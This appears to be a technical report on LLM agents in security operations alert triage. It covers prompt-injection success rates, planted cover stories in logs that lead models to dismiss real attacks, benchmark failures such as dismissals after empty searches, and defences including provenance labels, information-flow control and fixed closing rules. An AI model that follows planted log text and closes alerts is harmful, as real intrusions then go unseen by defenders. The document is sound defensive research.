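Some newer general-purpose agents resist prompt injection better, but current models differ widely. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts. The rate was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, barely below the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The less capable GPT-5.6 models did worse, at 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A SOC that chose a cheaper model to handle a large volume of alerts could therefore lose much of the progress.

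Retries raised the success rate here too. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, less than a sixth of the rate for 15 attempts. A vendor that reports only single-attempt results may therefore lead a SOC to underestimate what a persistent attacker can do.

None of these comparisons shows whether a cover story about a real attack would mislead Opus 5 or GPT-5.6. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditBench, which could help to answer that question. AuditBench contains system logs from Linux and Windows machines in more than 50 scenarios, both malicious and benign, and includes alert triage as a task. Researchers could give each model the same attacks with no added text, with harmless text and with a cover story, and count how many attacks the model misses entirely in each case.

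## Real attacks dismissed without any manipulation

When a model dismisses attacks in a test with planted text, it would have dismissed some of them without that text. The results therefore have to be compared with how often the same kind of system dismisses attacks when no text is planted.

Models can dismiss many real attacks even when no one has planted text to mislead them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, an October 2026 preprint by Saimon Amanuel Tsegai and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of how this happens because it records every search the model made before closing an alert.

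### Five ways to investigate an alert

Tsegai and colleagues built a test called ALERT-BENCH from a public collection of logs recorded during staged attacks on company networks. They replayed four days of these logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and took a fixed sample of 1,247 of the resulting alerts. Of these, 225 came from attacks and 1,022 from harmless activity.

Each investigation started with a single alert. The model could search the SIEM for related alerts, follow a network address or username through the logs, count events and look for unusual patterns. It then had to escalate the alert or dismiss it. The researchers used GPT-4.1 throughout but organised its work in five ways. Some of the counts below are calculated from their published rates.

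| Approach | How the model works | Attack alerts dismissed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated | Share of all alerts sent to analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 10.8% |
| ReAct | Searches step by step, using each result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) | 15 | 9.9% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) | 3 | 8.5% |
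| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) | 65 | 14.0% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its decision | 158 (70.2%) | 69 | 10.9% |

The simplest approach dismissed the fewest attacks. It also used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert, compared with about 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification, which dismissed the most.

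GPT-4.1 could recognise most of the attacks that were dismissed. All five approaches missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts, but each of the other 199 was escalated by at least one approach. A SOC that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would have missed only 11.6% of the attack alerts, but it would also have sent analysts 27.4% of all alerts and paid for five investigations of each alert. Only three of the 225 attack alerts were indistinguishable from ordinary activity, in that the same log line also appeared among the harmless events with a different timestamp and process number.

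### Why a short queue can look like success

Attacks made up 18.0% of the sample, so a perfect system would have sent 18.0% of the alerts to analysts. All five approaches sent fewer, so each must have dismissed some attacks.

Self-Consistency sent analysts the fewest alerts, 106, of which 103 were real attacks. It closed 1,141 alerts, including 122 attacks. A manager who saw only the queue would probably be pleased, because the system had removed more than nine-tenths of the work and almost never sent analysts a false alarm. A working SOC doesn't know what share of its alerts are attacks, so it can't tell from the length of the queue that the system is closing real ones.

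### A sample full of web scans

The attacks in the sample were unusually alike. Of the 225 attack alerts, 187 came from one detection rule for web server errors and 33 from a rule for repeated errors from the same source. Neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. A fixed instruction to escalate every alert from these two rules and dismiss the rest would have caught 220 of the 225 attacks with no false alarms, far better than any of the five approaches.

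That instruction would work badly in most SOCs, where broken links and mistyped addresses cause the same errors. Its success here shows that the test mostly measures whether a model can recognize that a minor web error is part of a scan. The attacker was looking for hidden pages and for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. Only two alerts concerned an attacker gaining higher privileges on a machine, so the results provide almost no evidence of how often a model would dismiss the later, more damaging stages of an intrusion.

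The percentages are also based on alerts, and one scan can cause dozens of them. Direct-Prompt dismissed 91 attack alerts but escalated 134 others from the same four-day campaign, so an analyst would very likely have noticed the scanning. An attack that triggers only one or two alerts is less likely to be caught this way.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may judge alerts better. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 recognised 96% of 50 real attacks, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all 50 and four of five in a second set. But each alert in that test came with a file of the relevant network traffic, so the models never had to decide where to look. GPT-4.1's results also depend on how developers use it. It missed only 3.1% of the ALERT-BENCH attacks inside AIDA, a system that Tsegai and colleagues designed to require stronger evidence for dismissing an alert.

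### When a search finds nothing

The clearest pattern in the transcripts is that GPT-4.1 dismissed real attacks far more often when its searches returned no records. Under ReAct, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search found anything, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Under Direct-Prompt, the rates were 80.0% and 27.6%. For harmless alerts, the difference was at most 2.8 percentage points, because the model dismissed nearly all of them either way.

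More searching often made ReAct less likely to escalate a real attack. It escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. The model seems to have treated each empty result as further evidence that nothing was wrong.

Part of this pattern may arise because some attacks are hard both to search for and to recognise. But a comparison of Direct-Prompt and ReAct suggests that the search results also affect whether an attack is escalated. On the 120 attack alerts for which both found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct 79. ReAct did worse overall partly because it more often found no records.

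To see how a poor search leads to a dismissal, suppose that an attacker's program requests thousands of likely page names from the shop's website, hoping to find a forgotten administration page. Most of the pages don't exist, so the server returns errors, and one of these errors raises an alert. An investigation might go as follows:

1. The model reads that a visitor asked for a page that doesn't exist.
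2. It searches the logs for other requests for that page. The attacker's program tried each name only once, so the search finds nothing else.
3. The model concludes that this was an isolated request, probably from a mistyped address or an old link.
4. It dismisses the alert, and nobody investigates the scan.

A search for the visitor's network address over the same few minutes would have found the thousands of other requests. AIDA made the same mistake in a second ALERT-BENCH scenario, where it searched for a web address that occurred only once in a scan, found only the original alert and dismissed it. A safeguard that checked for empty results would not have caught the error, because the search returned one record.

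Probability theory explains why one search is useful and the other isn't. After a search finds nothing, the odds that the alert is an attack become

odds before the search × P(finds nothing, if an attack) ÷ P(finds nothing, if harmless)

A search for the page name would find nothing whether or not the alert was an attack, so an empty result leaves the odds the same. If a search for the visitor's address would find nothing in 2% of attacks and 90% of harmless cases, an empty result lowers the odds of an attack in the sample from 225 ÷ 1,022 ≈ 0.22 to 0.22 × 0.02 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.005, or about a 0.5% chance. That is low enough to close the alert under the looser limit of 1% worked out earlier, but not under the strict limit of one in 10,000.

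Empty searches in ALERT-BENCH were, on average, useless for telling attacks from harmless alerts. Across all five approaches, the model dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of them (18.4%) were attacks. Picking alerts at random would be expected to give almost the same rate, 18.0%. When the model dismissed an alert after finding at least one record, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

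A search can also fail because the software expects a different word. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on commercial data services. One service returned 28,417 people for the job level "vp" but none for "vice_president", and it gave no error message to show that it hadn't recognised the term. A SIEM search could fail in the same way if an agent looked for an employee's full name and the logs contained only a short username.

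In 94 test runs that ended with no results, the models tried another term only 11 times and never found the missing records. In 41% of the runs, they told the user that nothing matching the request existed, though some of these answers included a caution. Li and colleagues advise agents to repeat the search without the filter, which can show whether the filter was the cause. The services didn't hold security logs, and the researchers declared an interest in the company whose platform they used, so the rates may not carry over to a SOC. The vp example is still a useful warning, because even a careful reading of an empty result wouldn't reveal the mistake.

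### Second thoughts that make things worse

In ALERT-BENCH, asking the model to check its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and turning 79 from right to wrong. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 and turning 132 from right to wrong.

Self-Refine's review mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised the number of harmless alerts sent to analysts from 8 to 65. After the review, it also escalated six fewer attacks overall. Chain-of-Verification's review changed decisions in both directions, and most changes in each direction were wrong. It reduced the number of correctly escalated attack alerts from 121 to 67.

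These reviews did better than chance at choosing which decisions to change. Before its review, Self-Refine had made about 117 wrong decisions and 1,130 right ones. The review corrected 14% of the wrong decisions and spoiled 7% of the right ones, but because there were almost ten times as many right decisions, it spoiled more than it corrected. If a system is already right nine times in ten, a review that finds some real errors will still lower its accuracy unless it leaves nearly every correct decision alone.

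Research outside security has found similar problems. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), repeated self-checking flagged more wrong answers but also more correct ones, and the models spoiled more answers than they fixed. Models may also overlook mistakes that appear to be their own. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that agents rejected a false claim more often when it appeared to come from an outside source than when the same words appeared to come from their own reasoning. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites Tsui's finding that 14 open models failed, on average, to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct in someone else's.

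Newer models sometimes benefit from reviewing their own choices. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models to choose between computer system designs, using a simulator that might be wrong, and then to review their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong choices and changed 10 right ones to wrong, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and changed 15 to wrong.

During the review, the models in that test could open files they had skipped the first time, so some of the corrections may have come from new evidence. In ALERT-BENCH, by contrast, 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes came without any new records, so GPT-4.1 was mostly reaching a different conclusion from the same information. If it had searched for the wrong thing the first time, rereading the result would not reveal the rest of the scan.

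### As little work for a dismissal as for an escalation

One clear sign of an attack can justify escalation, but ruling an attack out usually means looking in several places. A careful analyst would therefore search more before dismissing an alert than before escalating it.

GPT-4.1 didn't do this consistently under any of the five approaches. The number of searches it made before a dismissal ranged from 14% fewer to 25% more than before an escalation. Counting only the searches that found something makes the problem clearer:

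| Approach | Successful searches before a dismissal | Successful searches before an escalation |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Self-Refine | 1.35 | 1.61 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 1.68 | 2.55 |
| Self-Consistency (three investigations together) | 2.84 | 3.66 |

Direct-Prompt showed no difference. For the other approaches, some of the gap arises because the model tends to dismiss alerts when it finds nothing, and those alerts necessarily have few successful searches. The averages are low regardless, and ReAct typically closed an alert after finding one set of related records or none.

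None of the approaches required the model to investigate more fully before dismissing a possible attack, so it could stop once it had a plausible harmless explanation. The test also gave it no third option, such as reporting that the evidence was insufficient.

### Advice that deals with only part of an attack

A model that recognises an attack can still recommend too little. Its report may recommend disabling a stolen account but omit another step that would keep the attacker from returning. The omission amounts to advising no action on that part of the attack.

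*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, the March 2026 preprint by Xavier Cadet and colleagues, contains an example. Claude Sonnet 4's recommendations covered an average of 89% of the defenders' actions, but not all of them. The attack was part of a training exercise on a Windows network, and each period lasted about five minutes:

| Period | Defenders' actions that the model also recommended | Model's recommendations that the defenders also carried out |
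|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Second | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Third | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The 89% average depends on a generous scoring rule. If the model recommended disabling an account, Cadet and colleagues also credited it with resetting the password, because nobody can log in to a disabled account. This is reasonable, but counting the two actions separately would lower the average to 75%. The model's extra recommendations weren't necessarily mistakes, since the defenders may have skipped something useful.

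The model's report for the third period left out a reset of KRBTGT, the account whose secret key a Windows network uses to issue login tickets. An attacker who obtains this key can forge tickets for other users, so disabling one stolen account may not be enough to keep the attacker out. The model had recommended the reset in both earlier periods, so a team that followed all three reports would have carried it out, but an analyst who started a shift in the third period and read only the latest report might have missed it.

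A model can give incomplete advice because it has seen only part of the evidence. The system ran a fixed set of searches and passed summaries of the results to the model. When the researchers instead gave the models raw logs from a malware infection, only the first 0.6–4.3% of the entries fitted into the prompt. These entries showed mostly harmless activity from before the attack got under way, and none of the models identified any of the servers the attacker used.

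The prepared summaries also left out information. In another malware case, a search returned only the ten most frequent results and omitted the eleventh address that the attackers used to control infected machines. The list would have looked complete to an analyst, who could have blocked every address on it and still left the attackers one they could use.

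## Tracking where each piece of evidence came from

The list of ten addresses in the malware case looked complete because nothing beside it showed that a search had cut it short. A provenance control keeps this kind of information, recording where each piece of evidence came from and who could have written it. A SOC can use this record to decide which evidence may count towards dismissing an alert.

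### What to record about each field

A useful record lists, for each field, the system that produced it, who could have written its contents, any software that changed it before it reached the model, and which conclusions relied on it. The changes matter because a SIEM may shorten a browser name, a search may return only some of the results, and another model may have summarised the rest.

Linking a field to a conclusion is difficult. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes evidence that influenced a conclusion from evidence that supports it. For example, a false browser name may lead a model to call an attack benign without justifying that conclusion.

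For the shop's SQL injection alert, the record might look like this:

| Evidence | Who could have written it | Could it support a benign verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Search text | The visitor | No, but it can support an attack verdict |
| Browser name and referring page | The visitor | No |
| Network address | The server, although the visitor chooses where to connect from | Only if it matches another record, such as a booked test |
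| Time of the request | The server | Only if it matches another record |
| Status code and size of the reply | The server, although the visitor's request affects both | Partly, since an ordinary size suggests that this request disclosed little |
| Booking for a security test | The shop's security staff | Yes, if the address, time and target match |

The visitor's text can count against the visitor but not in their favour, because an attacker gains from adding an excuse and usually loses from making a request look more suspicious. The exception is an attacker who wants to distract analysts with false alarms, but these don't close an alert by themselves; they only waste the analysts' time.

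### Marking and escaping raw text

The weakest way to use provenance is to mark untrusted fields in the prompt and rely on the model to treat them as untrusted. Pandey and Bhujang tested a structured prompt that put each field between named tags and described the contents as untrusted data. With GPT-4o-mini, this helped considerably against forged authority, but against forged structure it reduced unsafe advice only from 39% to 37%.

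One possible reason for the small effect on forged structure is that planted text can contain its own tags. Pandey and Bhujang recommend escaping raw fields, though they didn't test this separately. Escaping replaces characters with a special meaning in the format, so that a forged closing tag reaches the model as ordinary text. This would prevent a conventional program from confusing it with a real tag, but a language model might still treat the log as finished if the planted text says in a plain sentence that it has ended.

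Nor does marking reliably stop cover stories, as Canale found in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*.

### Showing origins and requiring citations

A SOC can also show the analyst where each claim came from. If a summary includes the claim that an SQL injection has already been classified as benign, a label such as "source: web address, written by the visitor" would show that the classification came from the suspect.

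The software that fetches the data has to attach the source label, because an attacker can write a false one into the log. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which a single planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Matching each result to the request that produced it blocked this attack.

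Pandey and Bhujang also propose requiring a model to cite the specific fields behind any benign judgement. Software could then look up who wrote those fields and reject a judgement that relied only on the visitor's text. They haven't tested this either.

The citations would need to identify individual fields, because one log event can mix reliable and unreliable evidence. Canale's models had to give the ID of each event they relied on. For the shop's request, that ID would cover both the server's measurement of the reply and the visitor's browser name, so it wouldn't show which of them the model had relied on.

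A field-level citation could also be misleading, because it is only the model's account of its reasoning. The model might cite an ordinary reply size when the browser name had changed the verdict. The SOC could test for this by removing the browser name and running the model again. If the verdict changed from benign to malicious, the alert should go to an analyst. This check requires a second model call, and some verdicts change between runs even when the input is the same. It also doesn't work for the search text, because removing that would remove the attack.

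### Assurances that models don't check

Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models treat claims that something is safe in *Trusting the Tool*, an October preprint. Eleven model configurations from four vendors judged whether individual C and C++ functions contained a security weakness. The models also received notes in the style of a code-analysis tool. Some notes were false assurances that a safety check existed, and others were false alarms that a check was missing.

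False assurances reduced detection of real weaknesses by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. The model deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%.

When a separate prompt asked deepseek-chat to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm prompts the model to look for the missing check, whereas an assurance can lead it to stop looking. A cover story in a log is also an assurance, so it may mislead the model in the same way.

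Liu and Gao then tried adding provenance by printing, next to each note, any line of code it cited. In an exploratory test of deepseek-chat on 83 vulnerable functions, this didn't reduce the model's deference to false assurances, even though the printed lines contradicted the notes.

In that test, however, provenance meant the code that a claim referred to. The researchers didn't tell the model that an untrustworthy person had written the claim, so the result doesn't show whether labelling a claim "written by the visitor" would make a SOC's model less likely to accept it. They came closer to testing this when they reworded each assurance as something the tool had reported and the model should verify. Detection rose from 64% to 82% on the original functions, but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, a gain that could be due to chance.

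A separate checking step worked better. One call compared each claim with the code, and the model then received a list of the claims that the code contradicted. On new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For another model, qwen-plus, the rise from 78% to 84% could be due to chance. A SOC would find such a step harder to build. The code in these tests contained the answer, but the shop's log line can't confirm whether anybody booked a security test, so the checker would need access to the bookings.

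### Trust tiers

A SOC can go beyond marking fields by sorting evidence into trust tiers and letting only the higher tiers support a dismissal. The shop might put measurements from its servers and booking records from its security team at the top, tickets from employees in the middle, and text from visitors at the bottom.

The right tier depends on whom the alert concerns. An employee's written justification for emergency access normally deserves some trust, but in Canale's simulated insider attack, the suspect wrote the justification. The same problem arises when an outsider steals an employee's account and opens a ticket from it.

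Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a more flexible label that lists everybody who could have written a piece of data. When software combines two pieces, the result receives both lists:

{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

A SOC could apply this to triage by not letting anyone dismiss an alert based on evidence whose list includes the suspect. The employee's justification could then help dismiss an alert about a colleague, but not one about the employee.

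Every summary has to keep the labels. Otherwise, a claim that a visitor put in a browser name could end up in the assistant's case notes as "booked security test", with no record of who made it. Shah and Kathrotia call this authority collapse and cite an experiment in which it occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory systems and models. Storing a label for the source's authority with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions that had followed the collapse.

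Strict labelling can cause the opposite problem, where reliable evidence is marked as untrusted. If a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything it draws on, a single browser name makes the whole report untrusted, even the server's measurements. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

### Keeping untrusted data away from decisions

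Information-flow control enforces such labels at every step. Software labels all the data, passes the labels on to anything derived from it, and checks them before it carries out an action. In the simplest scheme, data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the combination rules are

T + T = T, T + U = U, U + U = U

Once a model has read an untrusted email, everything it writes afterward counts as untrusted, because nobody can reliably tell which input shaped its answer. A policy can then stop that output from triggering a payment, however persuasive the email was.

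This rule alone would stop many agents from doing useful work. Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, therefore hides untrusted data from the model that plans the task. The planner receives only a name for the data, such as "email 1", and can pass the data to another tool without reading it. If the task requires reading the contents, a second, isolated model with no tools can read them. FIDES can restrict that model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no.

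CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates the plan from the data more strictly and expresses the plan as a program in restricted Python. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a plan in CaMeL can't depend on the results that tools return while it runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how a policy layer checks where data came from before each tool call. It also warns that even restricted Python has features that make strong guarantees about data flow difficult.

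These designs prevent untrusted text from influencing the actions that the policies protect, if the labels and policies are correct. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in May 2025 with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. They counted 152 times that an ordinary agent without policies carried out the attacker's goal, and none for FIDES with policies switched on.

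The protection made the agent less capable. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Some of this loss comes from the model's difficulty working with hidden data. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other tasks failed by design, such as those that required the agent to read a file and make a payment based on its contents.

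Kolluri and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should also count how often an agent needs a person's approval. Their system, Prudentia (February 2026), builds on FIDES and gives the planner the labels and policies so it can avoid unnecessary violations. It can also ask a person to endorse a piece of untrusted data. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. The researchers counted interventions in runs without attacks and assumed the person would approve each request.

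### Why triage is a hard case

Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks that need the same steps whatever the data contains from tasks whose steps depend on the data. Forwarding three emails is the first kind, since the agent can forward them without reading them. Triage is the second kind, because a system that gave every alert the same verdict would be useless.

The shop's model has to read the search text to recognise an SQL injection. Information-flow control then treats its verdict as untrusted, because the visitor could have influenced it. A strict policy would forbid the system from closing any alert based on an untrusted verdict. This would protect against planted text, but if the model had no other grounds for dismissing alerts, analysts would receive all 110 of the day's alerts.

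FIDES lets a policy accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted data, because a single bit can't carry new instructions. This compromise works better for other tasks than for triage. If an assistant misjudges whether an email requests a meeting, the worst result is probably a missing or unwanted meeting. But in triage, the yes-or-no answer to "Is this an attack?" is what the attacker wants to change. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that planted text can still mislead the isolated model, for example by making it produce an empty summary.

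Having a person endorse the evidence doesn't avoid the problem either. If a browser name labels traffic as part of a scheduled test, an analyst would have to find out whether the test was real before endorsing the label, and that is most of the work of triage.

Advice to do nothing might also bypass the controls. By default, FIDES checks actions such as sending a message but treats the text it shows to a user as inconsequential. Its developers note that policies can cover that text where necessary. A SOC would need this extension because an analyst may close an alert after reading "no action needed".

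The AgentDojo results largely leave out this danger. The benchmark recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policies switched on, but Costa and colleagues discounted all three after inspecting them. The kinds of success they discounted included attacks that changed the agent's text but not its actions. Discounting such attacks is reasonable for an agent that makes payments, but a false summary can be enough to hide an intrusion from a SOC.

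The test also made labelling easier than it would be in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any planted instruction in AgentDojo targeted it. A SOC doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, so it has to work out who can write to each one. If it wrongly labels an error message as trusted, the policy will let through any text an attacker has put in that message.

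Information-flow control could still enforce a one-way rule in a SOC. The visitor's text could raise an alert's priority, but only evidence the visitor couldn't have written could lower the priority or close the alert. The model would remain useful for finding attacks.

### Who wrote a claim, and whether it is true

Provenance can show who might have written a claim, but not whether the claim is true. The shop's hired tester may honestly describe their work in the browser name, but that field is still untrusted because an attacker can also fill it in. Ignoring the claim would send a harmless alert to an analyst, while believing it would let an attacker pass as the tester by using the same words.

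Software can verify a ticket number even if it comes from a command line that the suspect wrote. It can extract the number, retrieve the ticket from a system that the suspect can't edit, and check whether the ticket covers this address, machine and time, and whether somebody other than the suspect approved it. The dismissal would then be based on the ticket, and the suspect's text would be used only to find it. The details have to match because an attacker may have seen or guessed the number of a genuine ticket.

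The software can't look up a vague excuse such as "routine maintenance". An analyst could ask the maintenance team, but the phrase itself shouldn't make a dismissal more likely.

Trusted sources can be wrong as well. The shop's calendar may still list a test that the tester cancelled. Liu and Gao point out that a false guarantee can come from a faulty tool or an outdated result as easily as from an attacker. If an attacker takes over the web server, they may be able to alter its measurements before the SIEM collects them. The reply size is then no longer as trustworthy as it was when the attacker was only a visitor.

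### Records for reconstructing a bad recommendation

Suppose the shop's assistant recommends no action on the SQL injection, and three weeks later the customer list turns up for sale. An investigator would want to know whether the model failed to account for the reply size, relied on the browser name or never received the relevant log entries. Querying the model again may not answer this, because the vendor may have updated it and, as Liu and Gao note, a model's answers can vary even at temperature 0.

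The SOC therefore needs to keep records from the time of the decision. Shah and Kathrotia propose a record for every point at which data enters or leaves the model, its memory or its tools. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, add details about retrieved documents, including their position in the prompt, because models may give more weight to text near the end. For a triage assistant, these proposals translate into roughly the following:

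- the original log entries and the exact text that reached the model after any shortening or reformatting
- the source, possible writers and trust label of each field
- every search and its results, including searches that found nothing
- the model's version, settings, instructions and full answer, with any fields it cited
- each check on the answer, its result, and whether a fixed rule or another model made it
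- the person or rule that closed the alert, and the time

The software around the model should write these records, because the model may misreport what it read. One design for small triage models, *HESP* (2026), keeps a write-ahead journal, a log that the software updates before it carries out each step. If the system fails halfway through an investigation, the journal still shows which step the system was about to take.

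The records also need protection from an attacker or a faulty agent. Shah and Kathrotia recommend a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the previous one. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code, so an altered record no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems they surveyed reported this kind of protection. A hash can't restore the original text, so the SOC also has to store the text and restrict access to it, because logs may contain personal data.

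Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 simulated agent runs, 120 of which contained a deliberate fault. The full records identified the exact step that caused the fault in 118 of the 120. A log of tool calls alone identified it in 20, and a standard tracing format identified it in 13. Without the links between inputs and outputs, the records identified it in only 58. The records were designed to expose these kinds of faults, so a real investigation would probably be harder.

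The records averaged about half a kilobyte each, excluding the original text, so storing them shouldn't be a serious obstacle. Deciding when to delete the originals is harder. If the assistant saves a conclusion to its memory, Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping the material it was based on for as long as the memory exists. Otherwise the shop could delete the log that contained the false browser name but keep the claim of a "booked security test" in its case notes, with no way to find out who made it.

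## Rules on when a model may close an alert

Records of who wrote each piece of evidence help an investigator after a bad dismissal. A SOC can also use them before an alert is closed, in a deterministic policy of fixed rules outside the model that determine which of its verdicts may take effect. Pandey and Bhujang propose one such rule, which would let a model recommend inaction only when the supporting evidence is explicit and software can check it. They also propose treating the model's output as advice only for high-severity alerts. They tested neither proposal.

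### A rule for the shop

In the shop, a booking for a security test is evidence that software can check. This rule closes an SQL injection alert only if it finds a matching booking:

```
decision = ESCALATE

if model_advice == "no action" and alert.severity != "high":
    for booking in security_team_calendar:
        if booking.status == "confirmed"
           and booking.website == alert.website
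           and booking.tester_address == alert.source_address
           and booking.start <= alert.time <= booking.end:
               decision = CLOSE
               reason = booking.id
```

An alert goes to an analyst by default and can be closed only if the calendar shows a matching booking. It therefore still reaches an analyst if the calendar is offline or the model's answer is garbled or missing. The model's advice only starts the calendar check, which ignores the browser name and search text. A false browser name that mentions a security test could therefore mislead the model but couldn't close the alert.

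On its own, this rule saves little work. Suppose 5 of the shop's 100 harmless alerts come from the hired tester and 95 from customers whose searches contain suspicious words. The rule closes five alerts, and analysts still receive 105 of the day's 110. To close more, the shop has to decide what evidence would prove each common innocent cause. For the customers, software could check the database's log to confirm that the server looked up the search text and never ran it as a command. A failed attack would also pass this check, so the shop should record the address in case the visitor tries something else.

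Limiting the form of the model's answer doesn't replace checking the evidence. In Pandey and Bhujang's labelling test, forged claims of authority led GPT-4o-mini to call 15% of attacks benign under structured prompting. The share rose to 33% when they also limited the model to a fixed set of labels. Neither setup checked whether an administrator had really approved the activity.

### How AIDA reaches a decision

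*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* takes a less strict approach, in which models still weigh the evidence but need more of it to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. The system, AIDA, works as follows:

1. A model called the Strategist decides what to look for and requests up to five searches.
2. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs the searches in the SIEM. It adds the results to a record that later steps can't overwrite, and notes whether each search found something, found nothing or failed.
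3. The Strategist proposes a verdict and cites the results that support it.
4. The Adversary, a separate call to the model, checks the verdict against the recorded evidence without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and for gaps that could change the verdict.
5. The Judge, another separate call, reads the verdict, the challenge and the evidence. It either decides or requests another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds.

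The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either evidence that explains the activity as harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. Under its instructions, failing to find related threats isn't enough by itself.

Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with GPT-4.1 on the same 1,247 ALERT-BENCH alerts as the five standard approaches. AIDA dismissed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), while the best standard approach dismissed 91 (40.4%). AIDA sent more alerts to analysts, 18.4% of the total compared with 8.5–14.0% for the standard approaches, but only 12 of the 230 alerts it sent were harmless.

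About 0.7% of the 1,017 alerts that AIDA dismissed were attacks. That meets the looser limit of 1% from the cost rule, but not the strict limit of one in 10,000. AIDA used about 34,000 tokens, took nearly 13 seconds and cost about $0.11 per alert. Handling the shop's 110 daily alerts would cost about $12.

### What the challenge adds

The Adversary and the Judge seem to have helped mainly by removing false alarms. In the main test, the Judge overturned the Strategist's verdict 31 times, and each time it changed a mistaken escalation into a correct dismissal. It never escalated an attack that the Strategist had proposed to dismiss, and it never requested a second round of searches.

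Tsegai and colleagues then removed roles from AIDA and tested each version on 300 of the alerts, 54 of which came from attacks. These counts are calculated from their published rates:

| Roles used | Attack alerts dismissed (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
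| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed as many attacks as the full system while using less than a fifth of the tokens, so most of the improvement over the standard approaches probably comes from the Strategist's instructions and the Executor's records. Under these instructions, the model should treat a missed attack as much worse than a needless escalation, try other searches when one finds nothing, and escalate if the alert itself contains clear signs of an attack. A SOC could copy the instructions without building the rest of AIDA.

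AIDA investigated more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, with an average of 4.8 searches compared with 2.3. But the evidence standard exists only in the models' prompts. Software checks the format of the Judge's answer, not whether the evidence justifies a dismissal. If there is still little evidence in the last round, the Judge has to choose a verdict anyway, whereas the shop's rule would escalate the alert.

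When the standard for closing an alert exists only in prompts, its effect depends heavily on the model. On the same 300 alerts, AIDA missed 4 of the 54 attack alerts with Qwen3.5 9B, 21 with the much larger GPT-OSS 120B and 49 with Llama 3.1 8B. With Gemma4 31B it missed none but escalated 31 harmless alerts.

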